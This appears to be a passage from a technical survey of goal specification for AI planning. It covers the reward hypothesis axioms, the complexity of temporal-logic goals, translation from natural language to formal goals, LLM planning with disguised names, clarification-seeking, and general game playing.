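Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what would have to be true of goals for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. They prove that a Markov reward function, with a discount that may vary between transitions, represents such a preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

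- *Completeness*: for any two distributions, the user prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
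- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t), a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on t.

The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and they guarantee a utility u for whole histories. A reward equal to the change in utility at each step would then represent the goal, but it might depend on everything that had happened so far. The fifth axiom removes this dependence, so the utility of a transition t followed by a history h becomes u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is a Markov reward.

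The button task violates the fifth axiom. In room 2, blue is better than red after a red press in room 1, but red is better than blue after a blue press. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a difference in value but can't reverse it. Adding memory to the state fixes this kind of failure, so a defender of the hypothesis can blame a poor description of the state.

Goals with limits on averages are harder to accommodate, because they can violate independence. Suppose a delivery company wants to earn as much as possible while averaging at most 0.1 breakages per run. A slow route earns 5 and breaks nothing. A fast route earns 10 but averages 0.2 breakages, so the company prefers the slow one. Now suppose a coin flip cancels half the runs on either route. The fast route then averages 0.1 breakages and earns 5, while the slow route earns 2.5, so the company now prefers the fast route. Memory doesn't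 help, because you can't tell from a single trajectory whether the policy meets the limit.

One response is that rational goals should obey independence, so a goal that violates it is no counterexample. Subramani and colleagues note that when only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of lotteries that a function of trajectories can't express must violate independence or continuity. Someone who accepts those axioms may therefore see little reason to want a more expressive formalism. But a company that wants to limit breakages across a whole fleet doesn't seem irrational. Completeness is also open to doubt. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on virtues such as justice and mercy, which a person may be unable to compare rather than indifferent between. They also argue that although psychology shows people often act against the axioms, this doesn't show that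 their goals violate them.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) presents open-ended evolution as a different kind of goal-directed behaviour from the one the hypothesis was meant to capture, but does not dispute the theorem.

An ordinary reward-maximising program may not be able to represent every goal that satisfies all five axioms. The theorem allows the discount to vary between transitions, but most such programs use a fixed one. Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis with showing that a fixed discount can't represent every preference that might count as rational.

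## Counting what richer goals cost to solve

A planner may accept a goal and still run out of time or memory before it finds a plan. Complexity theory measures how fast the time or memory a program needs can grow, in the worst case, as its input gets longer. A planner's input is a description of the world, so its length depends on the number of atoms, not the number of states. Ten more atoms make the description slightly longer but multiply the number of possible states by 1,024.

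Three classes of problem matter here:

- *PSPACE* problems need an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input, though the program may run for a very long time.
- *EXPTIME* problems need at most exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps for an input of length n.
- *2EXPTIME* problems need at most doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2ⁿ) steps.

Every PSPACE problem is also in EXPTIME, because a program with m bits of memory can be in only about 2ᵐ states, and if it repeats one, it loops forever. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

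### When every action has one outcome

Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete both for STRIPS and for the richer languages that Nebel compared. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* credits the STRIPS result to a 1994 paper by Tom Bylander.

Plans can be far too long to store. If 100 atoms are the digits of a binary counter and the only action adds one, getting from all zeros to all ones takes 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 actions, or about 10³⁰. But a program can generate this plan one action at a time, remembering only the current state and the number of actions so far, which takes about 200 bits. In worlds with more than one possible action, the program would have to guess the right one at each step. Walter Savitch proved that a program can avoid guessing by using at most about the square of that amount of memory.

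The same method works for LTLf goals, except that the program must also store the current state of the goal's automaton. The automaton may have exponentially many states, but the program can store the current one using one bit for each part of the formula and compute the next one from the formula. Planning for LTLf goals therefore remains PSPACE-complete when each action has only one outcome, so moving from end states to conditions over time doesn't raise the worst-case complexity class.

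### When the world can respond

Suppose that moving right from room 2 takes the robot sometimes to room 3 and sometimes to room 4. A policy for reaching room 4 has to work in both cases, so following a single trajectory is no longer enough. A program can instead work backwards from the goal. It starts with the set {room 4} and keeps adding rooms from which some action is certain to lead into the set. It adds room 3 first, then room 2, because both outcomes of moving right are now in the set, and then room 1.

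This takes time proportional to the number of states, which is exponential in the number of atoms. For reachability goals, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, and *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) cites proofs from 1998 and 2004 that it is at least this hard.

Earlier results for LTLf goals gave a single figure for the whole problem. In *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals* (2018), De Giacomo and Rubin separated the computation needed for a larger world from that needed for a longer goal, because worlds are typically large and goals small. Their results are the same for policies that must succeed whatever happens and for strong cyclic policies. The table adds the corresponding results for pure-past goals.

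| What grows | Reachability goals | Pure-past goals | LTLf goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, one outcome per action | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| World, uncertain outcomes | EXPTIME | EXPTIME | EXPTIME |
| Goal, uncertain outcomes | polynomial | EXPTIME | 2EXPTIME |

In the first two rows, a richer goal language makes no difference to the computation needed. Even when a user asks only for an end state, that computation grows exponentially with the size of the world.

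### Where the two exponentials come from

De Giacomo and Rubin prove that some LTLf goals need a doubly exponential amount of memory. Their example uses strings of digits, which we can replace with codes on parcels. Parcels pass a robot on a conveyor belt, each with a code of n binary digits. The belt then stops and a clerk reads out a code. The robot must press "accept" if a parcel with that code has gone past, and "reject" if not. An LTLf formula of length roughly n² can express this goal, because it only has to compare the clerk's code with one earlier code, digit by digit.

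The first exponential comes from turning the formula into a nondeterministic automaton. The automaton guesses which parcel will match and stores that parcel's code, which could be any of 2ⁿ.

The clerk hasn't spoken yet, so the robot can't guess which code it will be asked about and has to remember which codes have gone past. There are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of codes, and any two of them differ in at least one code. If the robot's memory were the same for both, the clerk could read out that code and the robot would give the wrong answer for one of them. Every strategy therefore needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) memory stages.

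| Digits in a code | Possible codes, 2ⁿ | Possible sets of codes, 2^(2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

The same thing happens in general when a program makes an automaton deterministic. The new automaton has to track the set of stages the guessing automaton might be in, and 2ⁿ stages have 2^(2ⁿ) subsets. De Giacomo and Rubin explain why a planner can't use the guessing automaton directly. If the robot made the guesses, it would have to know the future. If the world made them, it could keep guessing badly, so that a goal the robot had met would never be counted as met.

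These numbers count memory stages, and a program doesn't have to list them all. For five-digit codes, the robot needs only a checklist with 32 boxes. For 20-digit codes, it needs about a million boxes, which take up 128 kilobytes. A program that writes out every stage fails at much shorter codes than one that can work with the checklist directly.

### Synthesis against an adversary

*Reactive synthesis* is a more general problem than planning. The user divides the atoms into those the program controls and those its environment controls, and writes one formula about how both should change over time. The program must satisfy the formula whatever the environment does. In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL, where trajectories never end. De Giacomo and Vardi proved the same for LTLf and the more expressive LDLf in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on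 Finite Traces*.

Zhu notes that LTL algorithms are much more difficult in practice than those for LTLf, even though the worst case is the same. De Giacomo and Vardi attribute this to the step that makes the automaton deterministic, because researchers have struggled to find good algorithms for it when trajectories are infinite. The textbook method works well on finite trajectories, and Aminof and colleagues describe the resulting tools as more scalable than any earlier synthesis tools.

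*Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* (2016) argues that LTLf synthesis needs only single exponential time. The two results can't both be right, because some problems in 2EXPTIME are provably outside EXPTIME. Later papers, including two from 2026, still give the doubly exponential figure. The parcel example alone doesn't show which result is right, because deciding whether a strategy exists could be easier than writing one down.

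Hiding part of the world from the program doesn't raise the complexity class. The usual method tracks every state the world might be in, which would take triply exponential time for LTLf goals. De Giacomo and Vardi's *LTLf and LDLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* avoids this by building the automaton directly. Planning with hidden information and uncertain outcomes is 2EXPTIME-complete even for reachability goals, so LTLf goals are again no harder than reachability goals.

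### Cheaper ways to accept richer goals

Pure-past formulas remove one of the two exponentials. Ignoring constants, the deterministic automaton for a formula of length 3 has at most 2³ = 8 stages if the formula is pure-past and up to 256 if it is in LTLf. For length 5, the limits are 32 and about four billion. The two languages express the same goals, so using pure-past formulas seems to have no drawback.

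But the pure-past formula may have to be much longer than the LTLf formula. A planner can follow a pure-past goal by remembering one true-or-false fact for each temporal operator in it. The parcel goal needs 2^(2ⁿ) memory stages, and it takes about 2ⁿ such facts to distinguish them. For 20-digit codes, a pure-past version of that goal therefore has at least about a million operators, while the LTLf formula has a length in the hundreds or thousands. The best known methods for translating between the languages can take triply exponential time. The saving applies only to goals that people can state briefly in terms of the past, such as "the agent paid the fare before boarding the bus".

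*GR(1)*, short for general reactivity of rank 1, still uses infinite trajectories but restricts the form of the goal. In the central part of the goal, the program must keep doing certain things if the environment keeps doing certain others. For example, a robot must keep delivering parcels to room 4 if the door to that room keeps opening. The user can also add rules about the starting state and about single steps. Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar showed in 2006 that an algorithm can solve such problems in time proportional to the cube of the number of states. That time is still exponential in the number of atoms, but not doubly exponential. A user who wants the goal "room 3 before room 4" has to add atoms to store the memory it requires.

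Other restrictions make the algorithms simpler without lowering the worst case. De Giacomo and colleagues show that the automata for obligations, which combine safety and guarantee goals, can still have 2^(2ⁿ) stages. Once the automaton is built, finding a strategy takes time proportional to its size, whereas the same step for the full language LTLf+ is PSPACE-complete. If the inner formulas of an obligation are pure-past, its automaton is only singly exponential.

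### What the 2026 experiments measured

Most synthesis tools are *symbolic*, meaning they represent large sets of states by compact formulas or diagrams, much like the robot's checklist. De Giacomo and colleagues tested four symbolic algorithms for obligations on a laptop, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. On goals that an ordinary LTLf tool could also handle, most of the new algorithms were faster and solved more problems. This advantage came from building a separate automaton for each part of the goal, and it disappeared when the researchers supplied the goal as a single formula.

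The algorithm with the best theoretical guarantee generally did worst. It runs in linear time, while the other three can take quadratic time, but it first had to convert the automaton into a different representation, which often grew too large. In another test, removing redundant states shrank the automata by about 99%, but the symbolic representation needed only about 12% fewer bits and the running time barely changed.

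De Giacomo and a second group of colleagues studied agents that receive new goals partway through a task. They proved that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goals but polynomial in the number of steps the agent has already taken. Their program stores the automaton for each old goal and tracks its current state, so it only has to build an automaton for the new goal. A simpler version rewrites the old goals as formulas and starts again each time a goal arrives.

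Given an hour for each of 37 test settings, the program with stored automata added 892 of 1,230 goals and the simpler version added 692. In the smallest setting of a plant-watering problem, adding a goal took 9 seconds on average with stored automata and 155 seconds without. Neither version could add any goals about a nine-bit binary counter, although the version with stored automata had added 19 of 30 for eight bits.

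The counter result is weaker evidence about goals than it seems, because the formula for the first goal also had to describe how the counter works. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that, for planning worlds, a program can convert the description into an automaton directly, with one exponential blowup instead of two. Some of the computation attributed to "rich goals" in these tests therefore comes from writing the world description in the goal language.

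### Goals beyond any time limit

Some goal languages have no worst-case bound on solving time. In *hierarchical task network* planning, the user specifies tasks to perform instead of states to reach, and supplies methods that break each task into smaller ones. "Deliver the parcel" might become "fetch the parcel", "carry it to room 4" and "put it down". Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in the 1990s that no program can decide, for every such problem, whether a plan exists.

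The difficulty comes from combining methods that call themselves with tasks whose steps can be interleaved. Together they can encode the question of whether two grammars have a sentence in common, which no program can always answer. The problem becomes decidable if every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, so giving up some freedom in how tasks overlap makes it possible, at least in principle, to have a planner that always finishes.

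### Goals that an agent cannot reliably learn

All the results so far assume that the planner has a correct description of the world. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) considers an agent that has to learn how the world works. It examines when such an agent is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of trials fixed in advance. That number may depend on the size of the world and on how close to optimal the policy must be, but not on the unknown probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that this is possible only for LTL formulas whose truth is settled within some fixed number of steps.

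For example, suppose a robot is in a room with two levers. Each pull of one lever opens a door to the goal room with probability p, and each pull of the other opens a trapdoor with the same probability. If neither opens, nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which lever is which. For the goal "eventually reach the goal room", always pulling the door lever is certain to succeed, however small p is, and always pulling the trapdoor lever never succeeds.

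If p is one in a billion, the chance that either door has opened after a million pulls is still only about 0.1%, so the robot has to pick a lever almost at random. More pulls would help for this p, but any fixed number of pulls is too few for some smaller p.

A deadline removes the problem. If the robot has to reach the goal room within ten steps and p is one in a billion, it succeeds only about once in a hundred million attempts even when it pulls the right lever. Pulling the wrong lever therefore barely lowers its chance of success, so its policy is still nearly optimal.

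This result shows that a goal lower on the scale of goal languages is not always easier to learn. An agent can't learn "Reach the goal room at some point" with such a guarantee, even though it is a reachability goal, at the bottom of the scale. It can learn "Reach it within ten steps," which is a condition over time and so higher on the scale. Discounted rewards are learnable for a similar reason, since anything that happens late enough hardly counts.

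Extra information also helps. If the robot knows p is at least 1%, it has a more than 99% chance of learning which lever is which within 500 pulls. Yang and colleagues' theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every possible world, but an agent may still learn successfully in the worlds it is likely to encounter.

### Should expensive goals count for less?

A planner that accepts every LTLf formula but finishes only on the shortest ones isn't much more useful than blind generate-and-test, so an assessor has some reason to give a search process less credit for goals from a language that is hard to plan for. But a complexity class describes the worst formulas in a language, and the same language contains easy ones. The LTLf formula ◇p₄, for example, requires only that the parcel reach room 4, and it takes no more computation than a reachability goal. Discounting every goal in the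 language would penalise an LTLf planner even on goals that a simpler planner also accepts.

The computation needed to solve a goal also depends on how the user states it, as pure-past formulas show, so two statements of the same goal could earn different amounts of credit. An assessor who counts only the goals a planner achieves within a time limit has already accounted for this computation, so a further discount would count it twice.

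Defenders of rich languages add that the worst cases are rare. De Giacomo and Rubin point to the formulas that companies use to describe business processes, which combine patterns with very small deterministic automata. Some of the best tools for building LTLf automata first translate the formula into a logic whose worst case is far beyond doubly exponential, and they still perform well. Reachability planning also relies on worst cases being rare, since it is already PSPACE-complete.

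But "rare" only means something relative to a set of goals, and researchers often write their own test goals. The pure-past paper introduces its own because no suitable collection existed, and the goals chosen are short in both languages. The paper's translator easily beat its rivals on most of them, but this doesn't tell us how often users' goals are short in both languages.

Solving time can also jump suddenly as goals get longer. In one of the 2026 incremental tests, an agent offered three services and had to carry out a sequence of actions for each request. The program added 35 of 40 goals when each service took three actions, but only six when each took four, because it ran out of time building the automaton for the seventh. An assessor who tested only the shorter sequences would have had no warning of this, so it makes sense to keep lengthening the goals until the planner fails and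 to report the length at which it does.

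## Goals stated in natural language: range against determinacy

English can state every goal in the sections above, because anyone can read a formula aloud in English. It can also state goals that some of the formal languages can't. For example, English can require the robot to spend as many moments in room 1 as in room 3, which LDLf can't, or require that room 4 always remain reachable, which LTL can't. An English goal can also refer to things for which the delivery world has no atom, such as the visitors in "Get the parcel out of the way before the visitors come."

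A goal language needs a rule that determines which trajectories satisfy each statement, and English comes with only part of one. *Determinacy* is the degree to which a goal statement settles which trajectories count as success. An LTLf formula is fully determinate because it is either true or false of any trajectory. An English sentence can leave many trajectories undecided, in which case it doesn't define a set that can be compared with the sets other languages can express. English therefore has no fixed place on the scale until somebody supplies the rest of the rule, although it appears to belong at the top.

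### One instruction, three goals

Suppose a user in room 1 tells the robot, "Check the rooms and bring the parcel, but stay out of room 4 until it is charged." The robot starts in room 1 and the parcel lies in room 3. The parcel contains a battery lamp, and a charger in room 1 works for both the lamp and the robot. Let c mean that the robot has charged and d that the parcel has. The sentence has at least three reasonable readings:

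- **A.** The robot visits all four rooms and charges itself before it enters room 4: ◇r₁ ∧ ◇r₂ ∧ ◇r₃ ∧ ◇r₄ ∧ (¬r₄ U c).
- **B.** Rooms 1 to 3 are enough, and the robot needs to charge only if it wants to enter room 4: ◇r₁ ∧ ◇r₂ ∧ ◇r₃ ∧ (□¬r₄ ∨ (¬r₄ U c)).
- **C.** "It" is the parcel, so the robot visits all four rooms but charges the parcel before it enters room 4: ◇r₁ ∧ ◇r₂ ∧ ◇r₃ ∧ ◇r₄ ∧ (¬r₄ U d).

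Each reading also requires the parcel to lie in room 1 at the end, which adds ◇(Last ∧ p₁) to all three formulas.

| Plan | Actions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, pick up, left, left, put down | 6 | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Charge robot, right, right, right, left, pick up, left, left, put down | 9 | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Right, right, pick up, left, left, put down, charge parcel, right, right, right | 10 | fails | fails | succeeds |
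| Charge robot, then carry out the 10-action plan | 11 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The shortest plan has 9 actions under reading A, 6 under B and 10 under C, so a planner that minimises actions would behave differently under each reading. The 11-action plan satisfies all three, so a planner could use it without determining which reading was intended, but it has almost twice as many actions as B needs. This only works when the readings are compatible. If "bring the parcel" might mean to room 1 or to room 2, no plan can end with the parcel in both.

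Formal languages force choices that English speakers rarely notice, as with "room 3 before room 4". In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), for example, the simplest formula for visiting a kitchen and then a fridge accepts a trajectory in which both visits happen at the same moment.

### Translating the sentence first

One design has a language model translate the sentence into PDDL or LTL and then gives the result to a planner. The formula determines what counts as success. The user can type anything, but the effective goal language is the formal one, because the system can only pursue goals that the translator can write and the planner can handle. (Language models can translate the rules of a game into code in the same way.)

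Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, put this limit into a formula:

accuracy = P(the translator can write the intended formula) × P(it gets the formula right, given that it can write it)

A translator's accuracy can't exceed the share of intended formulas it can express. One translator, small enough to run on a robot, answers a fixed list of questions about each instruction, such as whether the robot must avoid some place, and builds a formula from the answers. On a benchmark of 678 instructions, the list covered 674 of the intended formulas (99.4%), but the translator got only 80.0% right. Nearly all its errors came from misreading instructions whose formulas it could express.

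Fouilhé and colleagues' framework for goals stated in conversation lets the user see when a goal can't be translated. Its goal translator turns "never bring kids shopping" into □¬at(kid, store), and it is defined to return nothing if no LTLf formula fits the sentence. A translator without that option would have to return a formula that doesn't fit, and the user might not notice the mismatch.

A translation can fail in three ways. It may not parse, it may describe a problem with no solution, or it may describe a solvable problem that the user didn't ask about. A planner can detect the first two failures but not the third. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to detect the third, with 145,918 pairs of descriptions and PDDL problems. Its checker first adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is. It then looks for a way to match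 the objects in the generated problem and the reference problem so that the starting states and goals coincide. GPT-4o's output parsed 96.1% of the time and was solvable 94.4% of the time, but it was correct only 24.8% of the time. Some of that gap had little to do with understanding goals, because the models often added type declarations that are common in published versions of the same puzzles but absent from the version in the prompt.

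Newer models have nearly closed the gap on these puzzles. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to three attempts per problem, with feedback from a parser, a planner and a second language model that judged whether the output was faithful. For LTL, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *LTLGuard* (2026) report results for older or smaller models. The test sets differ, so only the gaps within each row are comparable.

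| Translator | Target | Parses | Solvable | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Zuo and colleagues) | PDDL | 96.1% | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (Rosa and colleagues) | PDDL | 100% | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (Rosa and colleagues) | PDDL | 100% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Opus 4.7 (Rosa and colleagues) | PDDL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o with examples (*NeuroNL2LTL*) | LTL | 78.2% | not reported | 14.7% |
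| Mistral-7B with added tools (*LTLGuard*) | LTL | 92.8% | not reported | 38.5% |

In both LTL rows, help with the format improved syntax much more than meaning. Without the added tools, only 10.0% of Mistral-7B's formulas parsed and 7.1% were right. GPT-4o's main fault was using names for facts that didn't match those it was given. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) had found the same weakness in earlier systems, which needed someone else to first replace the names in a sentence with placeholders.

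The best current models do far better on LTL as well. Schön and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on three benchmarks, counting a formula as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the reference. Opus scored 91.0% on the 678 instructions, 74.0% on deeply nested formulas and 97.2% on commands for a mine rover. GPT-6 Astra scored within three percentage points of Opus on each benchmark.

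Output is harder to assess when problems involve time or quantities. On 60 PDDL problems with durations or numbers, the pipeline of Rosa and colleagues accepted 93–100% of the output from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but only 7–25% matched the reference. This comparison is strict, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the meaning is wrong. On the Planetarium puzzles, Opus 4.7 got every meaning right in a run where only 77% of its output passed the same test. The language model that judged faithfulness can't settle the question either, because the researchers agreed with only 13 of the 24 verdicts they checked by hand.

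All these scores depend on each sentence having one right formula. The nested formulas meet this condition because *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) starts with a formula and produces the sentence from it, using English templates such as "φ₁ holds until φ₂ holds". Ordinary instructions don't start from a formula. For example, Schön and colleagues use □(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)) for an instruction to avoid parking lot 2, each time the robot is at street 5, until it gets to house 4. The "until" in this formula also requires the robot to reach house 4 eventually, but many people would say the robot had obeyed the instruction if it avoided the parking lot forever and never went to house 4. High scores on such benchmarks show that a model can recover a meaning somebody has already fixed, but they don't show that it would notice when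 an instruction has no fixed meaning.

### Acting on the sentence directly

In the other design, a model goes straight from the sentence to a plan or to movements. Because it doesn't translate the sentence into a formula, it could in principle pursue goals that no formula captures, but it also has no separate definition of success. The user can judge whether the result meets the goal, but this is the opaque test that GPS's designers rejected, and two users may disagree.

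Without a definition, it is also hard to tell whether the model is using the instruction. Several robot models that take camera images and a sentence as input have done badly on the test from the second section, which changes only the goal. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a meaningless string of letters, and the robot made nearly the same movements. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that such models tend to carry out the task they were trained on in a scene even when the instruction is empty or specifies a different task. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The training and test scenes were so alike that the model could usually infer the task from the image.

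These robots accept every English sentence, but in those scenes they behave as if they had only one goal per scene. An assessor who tested only the instruction that went with each scene would have concluded that the robots understood it.

### Planning when the names are disguised

Language models can also plan directly from a formal problem, so their ability to use a goal can be tested separately from their ability to interpret one. Consistently replacing every name in a PDDL problem with a random string doesn't change its solutions or affect a classical planner. If a language model does worse after the change, it must have relied on what the names suggested as well as the stated rules and goal.

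In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains and checked every plan with a validator. The counts below come from the paper's 2026 version. Scorpion Maidu was the best of three classical planners.

| Planner | Solved, familiar names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
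| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |

Gemini often recognised four of the eight domains despite the disguise, for example by identifying a grid with pushable boxes as Sokoban. Recognition doesn't seem to have inflated its score much, since Gemini solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised.

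Smaller models depend more on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the actions and facts in 40 block-stacking problems, a quarter of the names at a time. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 of the original problems and 16 of the fully renamed ones. It always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible after renaming. Obadinma and Zhu (2026) report in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* that deliberately misleading names usually harm planning more than random ones, although a model asked to work out what the names stand for can often do so and then plan well.

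If a model reaches a goal written in random strings, it can't have done so by guessing what people usually want in such a situation, unless it recognised the domain. Gemini's 231 successes under renaming are therefore good evidence that it uses the stated goal. A drop under renaming doesn't show that a model ignores the goal, because renaming also disguises the actions and the starting state. Renaming can't be used to test goals written in ordinary sentences, since replacing "parcel" and "charged" with random strings would remove the meaning as well as the hints.

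### Asking before planning

The robot could settle what its instruction means by asking "What has to be charged?" and, if the answer is the robot, "Do you need me to check room 4?" But in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that language models tend to commit to one reading of an incomplete request instead of asking. When prompted to clarify, the models either asked every time or asked questions too vague to help. Li and colleagues trained a model with a reward that depends partly on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

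In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) call a goal statement misaligned if some sequence of actions satisfies it without satisfying what the person wants. The robot's goal is misaligned in this sense if the user means A and the robot has been given B, because the six-action plan satisfies B but not A. In their experiments, a person's goal consisted of two to six facts, and the researchers removed some of them from the version they gave the model. The model also saw the plan the person had expected, and it had to name the complete goal. None of the models asked any questions without being prompted to.

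In the block-stacking domain, prompting Gemma-4-26B to ask questions raised its share of exactly right goals from 11–13% to 42–47%. In the four other domains, the change ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of 14. Qwen3.5-27B got worse in several domains, falling from 52% to 37% in one. After receiving replies to its questions, it more often added facts that the user didn't want. Another language model played the user and sometimes made false statements or simply listed the goal, so the results may not carry over to conversations with people.

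Even an agent that knows what to ask may not ask it. The agents in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which turn requests into database queries, listed the ambiguities they needed to resolve and then often wrote the query without asking about all of them. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) makes the agent less likely to skip a question by treating the question as an action, with an ambiguous goal as its precondition and a specified goal as its effect. The agent gets this action instead of the tools it would otherwise use next.

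A robot can resolve some doubts by examining its surroundings instead of asking the user. The planner in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) lists which facts are confirmed, suspected or ruled out, and uses the unresolved ones to decide where to look next. The delivery robot could find out whether the parcel has a battery by looking, but if there is one, only the user can say what "it" meant in the instruction.

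### Letting the user see the consequences

People can't always answer a clarifying question, because the answer may depend on what they would have to give up for each option. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore let the user revise the goal after seeing a plan. At each step, the user chooses which goals the plan must satisfy, and the system returns a sample plan or reports that none exists. The user can then ask why a goal is missing or what it would take to include it.

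The answers use two kinds of set. A *minimal unsolvable subset* is a group of goals that no plan can satisfy together, but that becomes solvable if any one goal is dropped. A *minimal correction set* is a group of goals whose removal makes the rest possible, with no goal removed unnecessarily. Suppose the user chooses reading A, then adds a limit of eight actions. The shortest plan takes nine, so the system finds no plan. Visiting room 4, charging the robot first, delivering the parcel and finishing within eight actions form a minimal unsolvable subset, and dropping any one of the four solves the problem. A user who learns this may decide that room 4 never mattered much. Analyzing the original sentence could not have revealed that.

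Fouilhé and colleagues tested the explanations on 131 people, who had 15 minutes to choose among 19 conflicting goals for a family's afternoon. Those who could ask questions in their own words scored 20.8 out of 27 on average, and those who picked questions from a fixed list scored 20.5, not a significant difference. But the conversational group rated its explanations as more helpful. Because the researchers had switched off the goal translator to give everyone the same task, the study doesn't show how well people can create new temporal goals by talking.

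### Does vagueness count against a goal?

Defenders of natural language can argue that a vague goal is often the right one to give. Fouilhé and colleagues describe planning as a process that can begin before the goals and preferences are fully defined. A parent may not know whether cooking dinner matters more than a child's match until there isn't time for both. A system that required a complete formula at the start would force the parent to guess, much as PDDL3 users must guess weights.

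Some of this flexibility doesn't require vagueness, though. A goal is vague only if the user hasn't settled whether some trajectory would satisfy it. "Make a tower of height 3" leaves the choice of blocks open, and Planetarium accepts any of them, but the goal is still determinate, and a formal language can express it with "or".

That is a serious problem for a measure, because a tester who picks a reading after seeing the plan can count the 6-, 9- and 10-action plans all as successes, and almost any planner will score well. One remedy is to write down the plausible readings in advance and report both how often the plan satisfies all of them and how often it satisfies at least one. For the robot's instruction, only the 11-action plan satisfies every reading, but all four plans satisfy at least one. Another remedy is to give a real or simulated user a definite goal that the system can't see,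 let the system ask questions, and score the plan against that goal.

Both remedies need interpretations that someone can check, so an English goal counts only if the tester can state it precisely. A system that accepts "make the office more pleasant" may well be useful, but that goal can't add to its score until somebody decides what a pleasant office is.

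## Testing one search method on unseen rules and goals: general game playing

In *general game playing*, a program receives the rules and payoffs of an unfamiliar game in a logical language, so its goal is precise from the start. It has a short time to study them before it has to play. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could not have done this, because its programmers had done most of the analysis of chess in advance.

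An annual competition has used this format since 2005. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes how a program called the game manager sends each player its role, the game description and two time limits, one for studying the rules and one for each move. The games range from simple puzzles to variants of familiar board games, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once.

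A new game usually changes both the world description and the goal. Doing well on many games shows that a player can handle new combinations of the two, but not how it would respond if only the goal changed. The competition's language makes this easy to test.

### How a game description states a goal

In the Game Description Language (GDL), a position is a set of facts, like a state in STRIPS. Logical rules built around a few keywords define the game. Michael Thielscher added the last two keywords in the table in 2010 so that GDL could also describe games with chance and hidden information.

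| Keyword | Meaning |
|---|---|
| role(r) | r is one of the players |
| init(f) | fact f is true at the start |
| true(f) | f is true now |
| legal(r, m) | r may make move m now |
| does(r, m) | r is making move m |
| next(f) | f will be true after the current moves |
| terminal | the game is over |
| goal(r, v) | r receives payoff v |
| random | a player that picks any of its legal moves with equal probability |
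| sees(r, p) | r learns p from the current moves |

After each move, the new position consists only of the facts that the "next" rules produce, so a closed door stays closed only if a rule carries that fact forward.

Thielscher, in *The General Game Playing Description Language Is Universal*, uses the Monty Hall game as an example. The random player hides a car behind one of three doors while the candidate chooses a door. The random player then opens a door that the candidate didn't choose and that doesn't hide the car. Finally, the candidate either keeps the original door or switches to the other closed one. The whole description takes about 40 lines, and this one rewards the candidate for finding the car:

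```
goal(candidate,100) <= true(chosen(?d)), true(car(?d)).
```

Here `?d` stands for any door, so the candidate receives 100 if the chosen door is the one with the car. Another line gives the candidate 0 otherwise.

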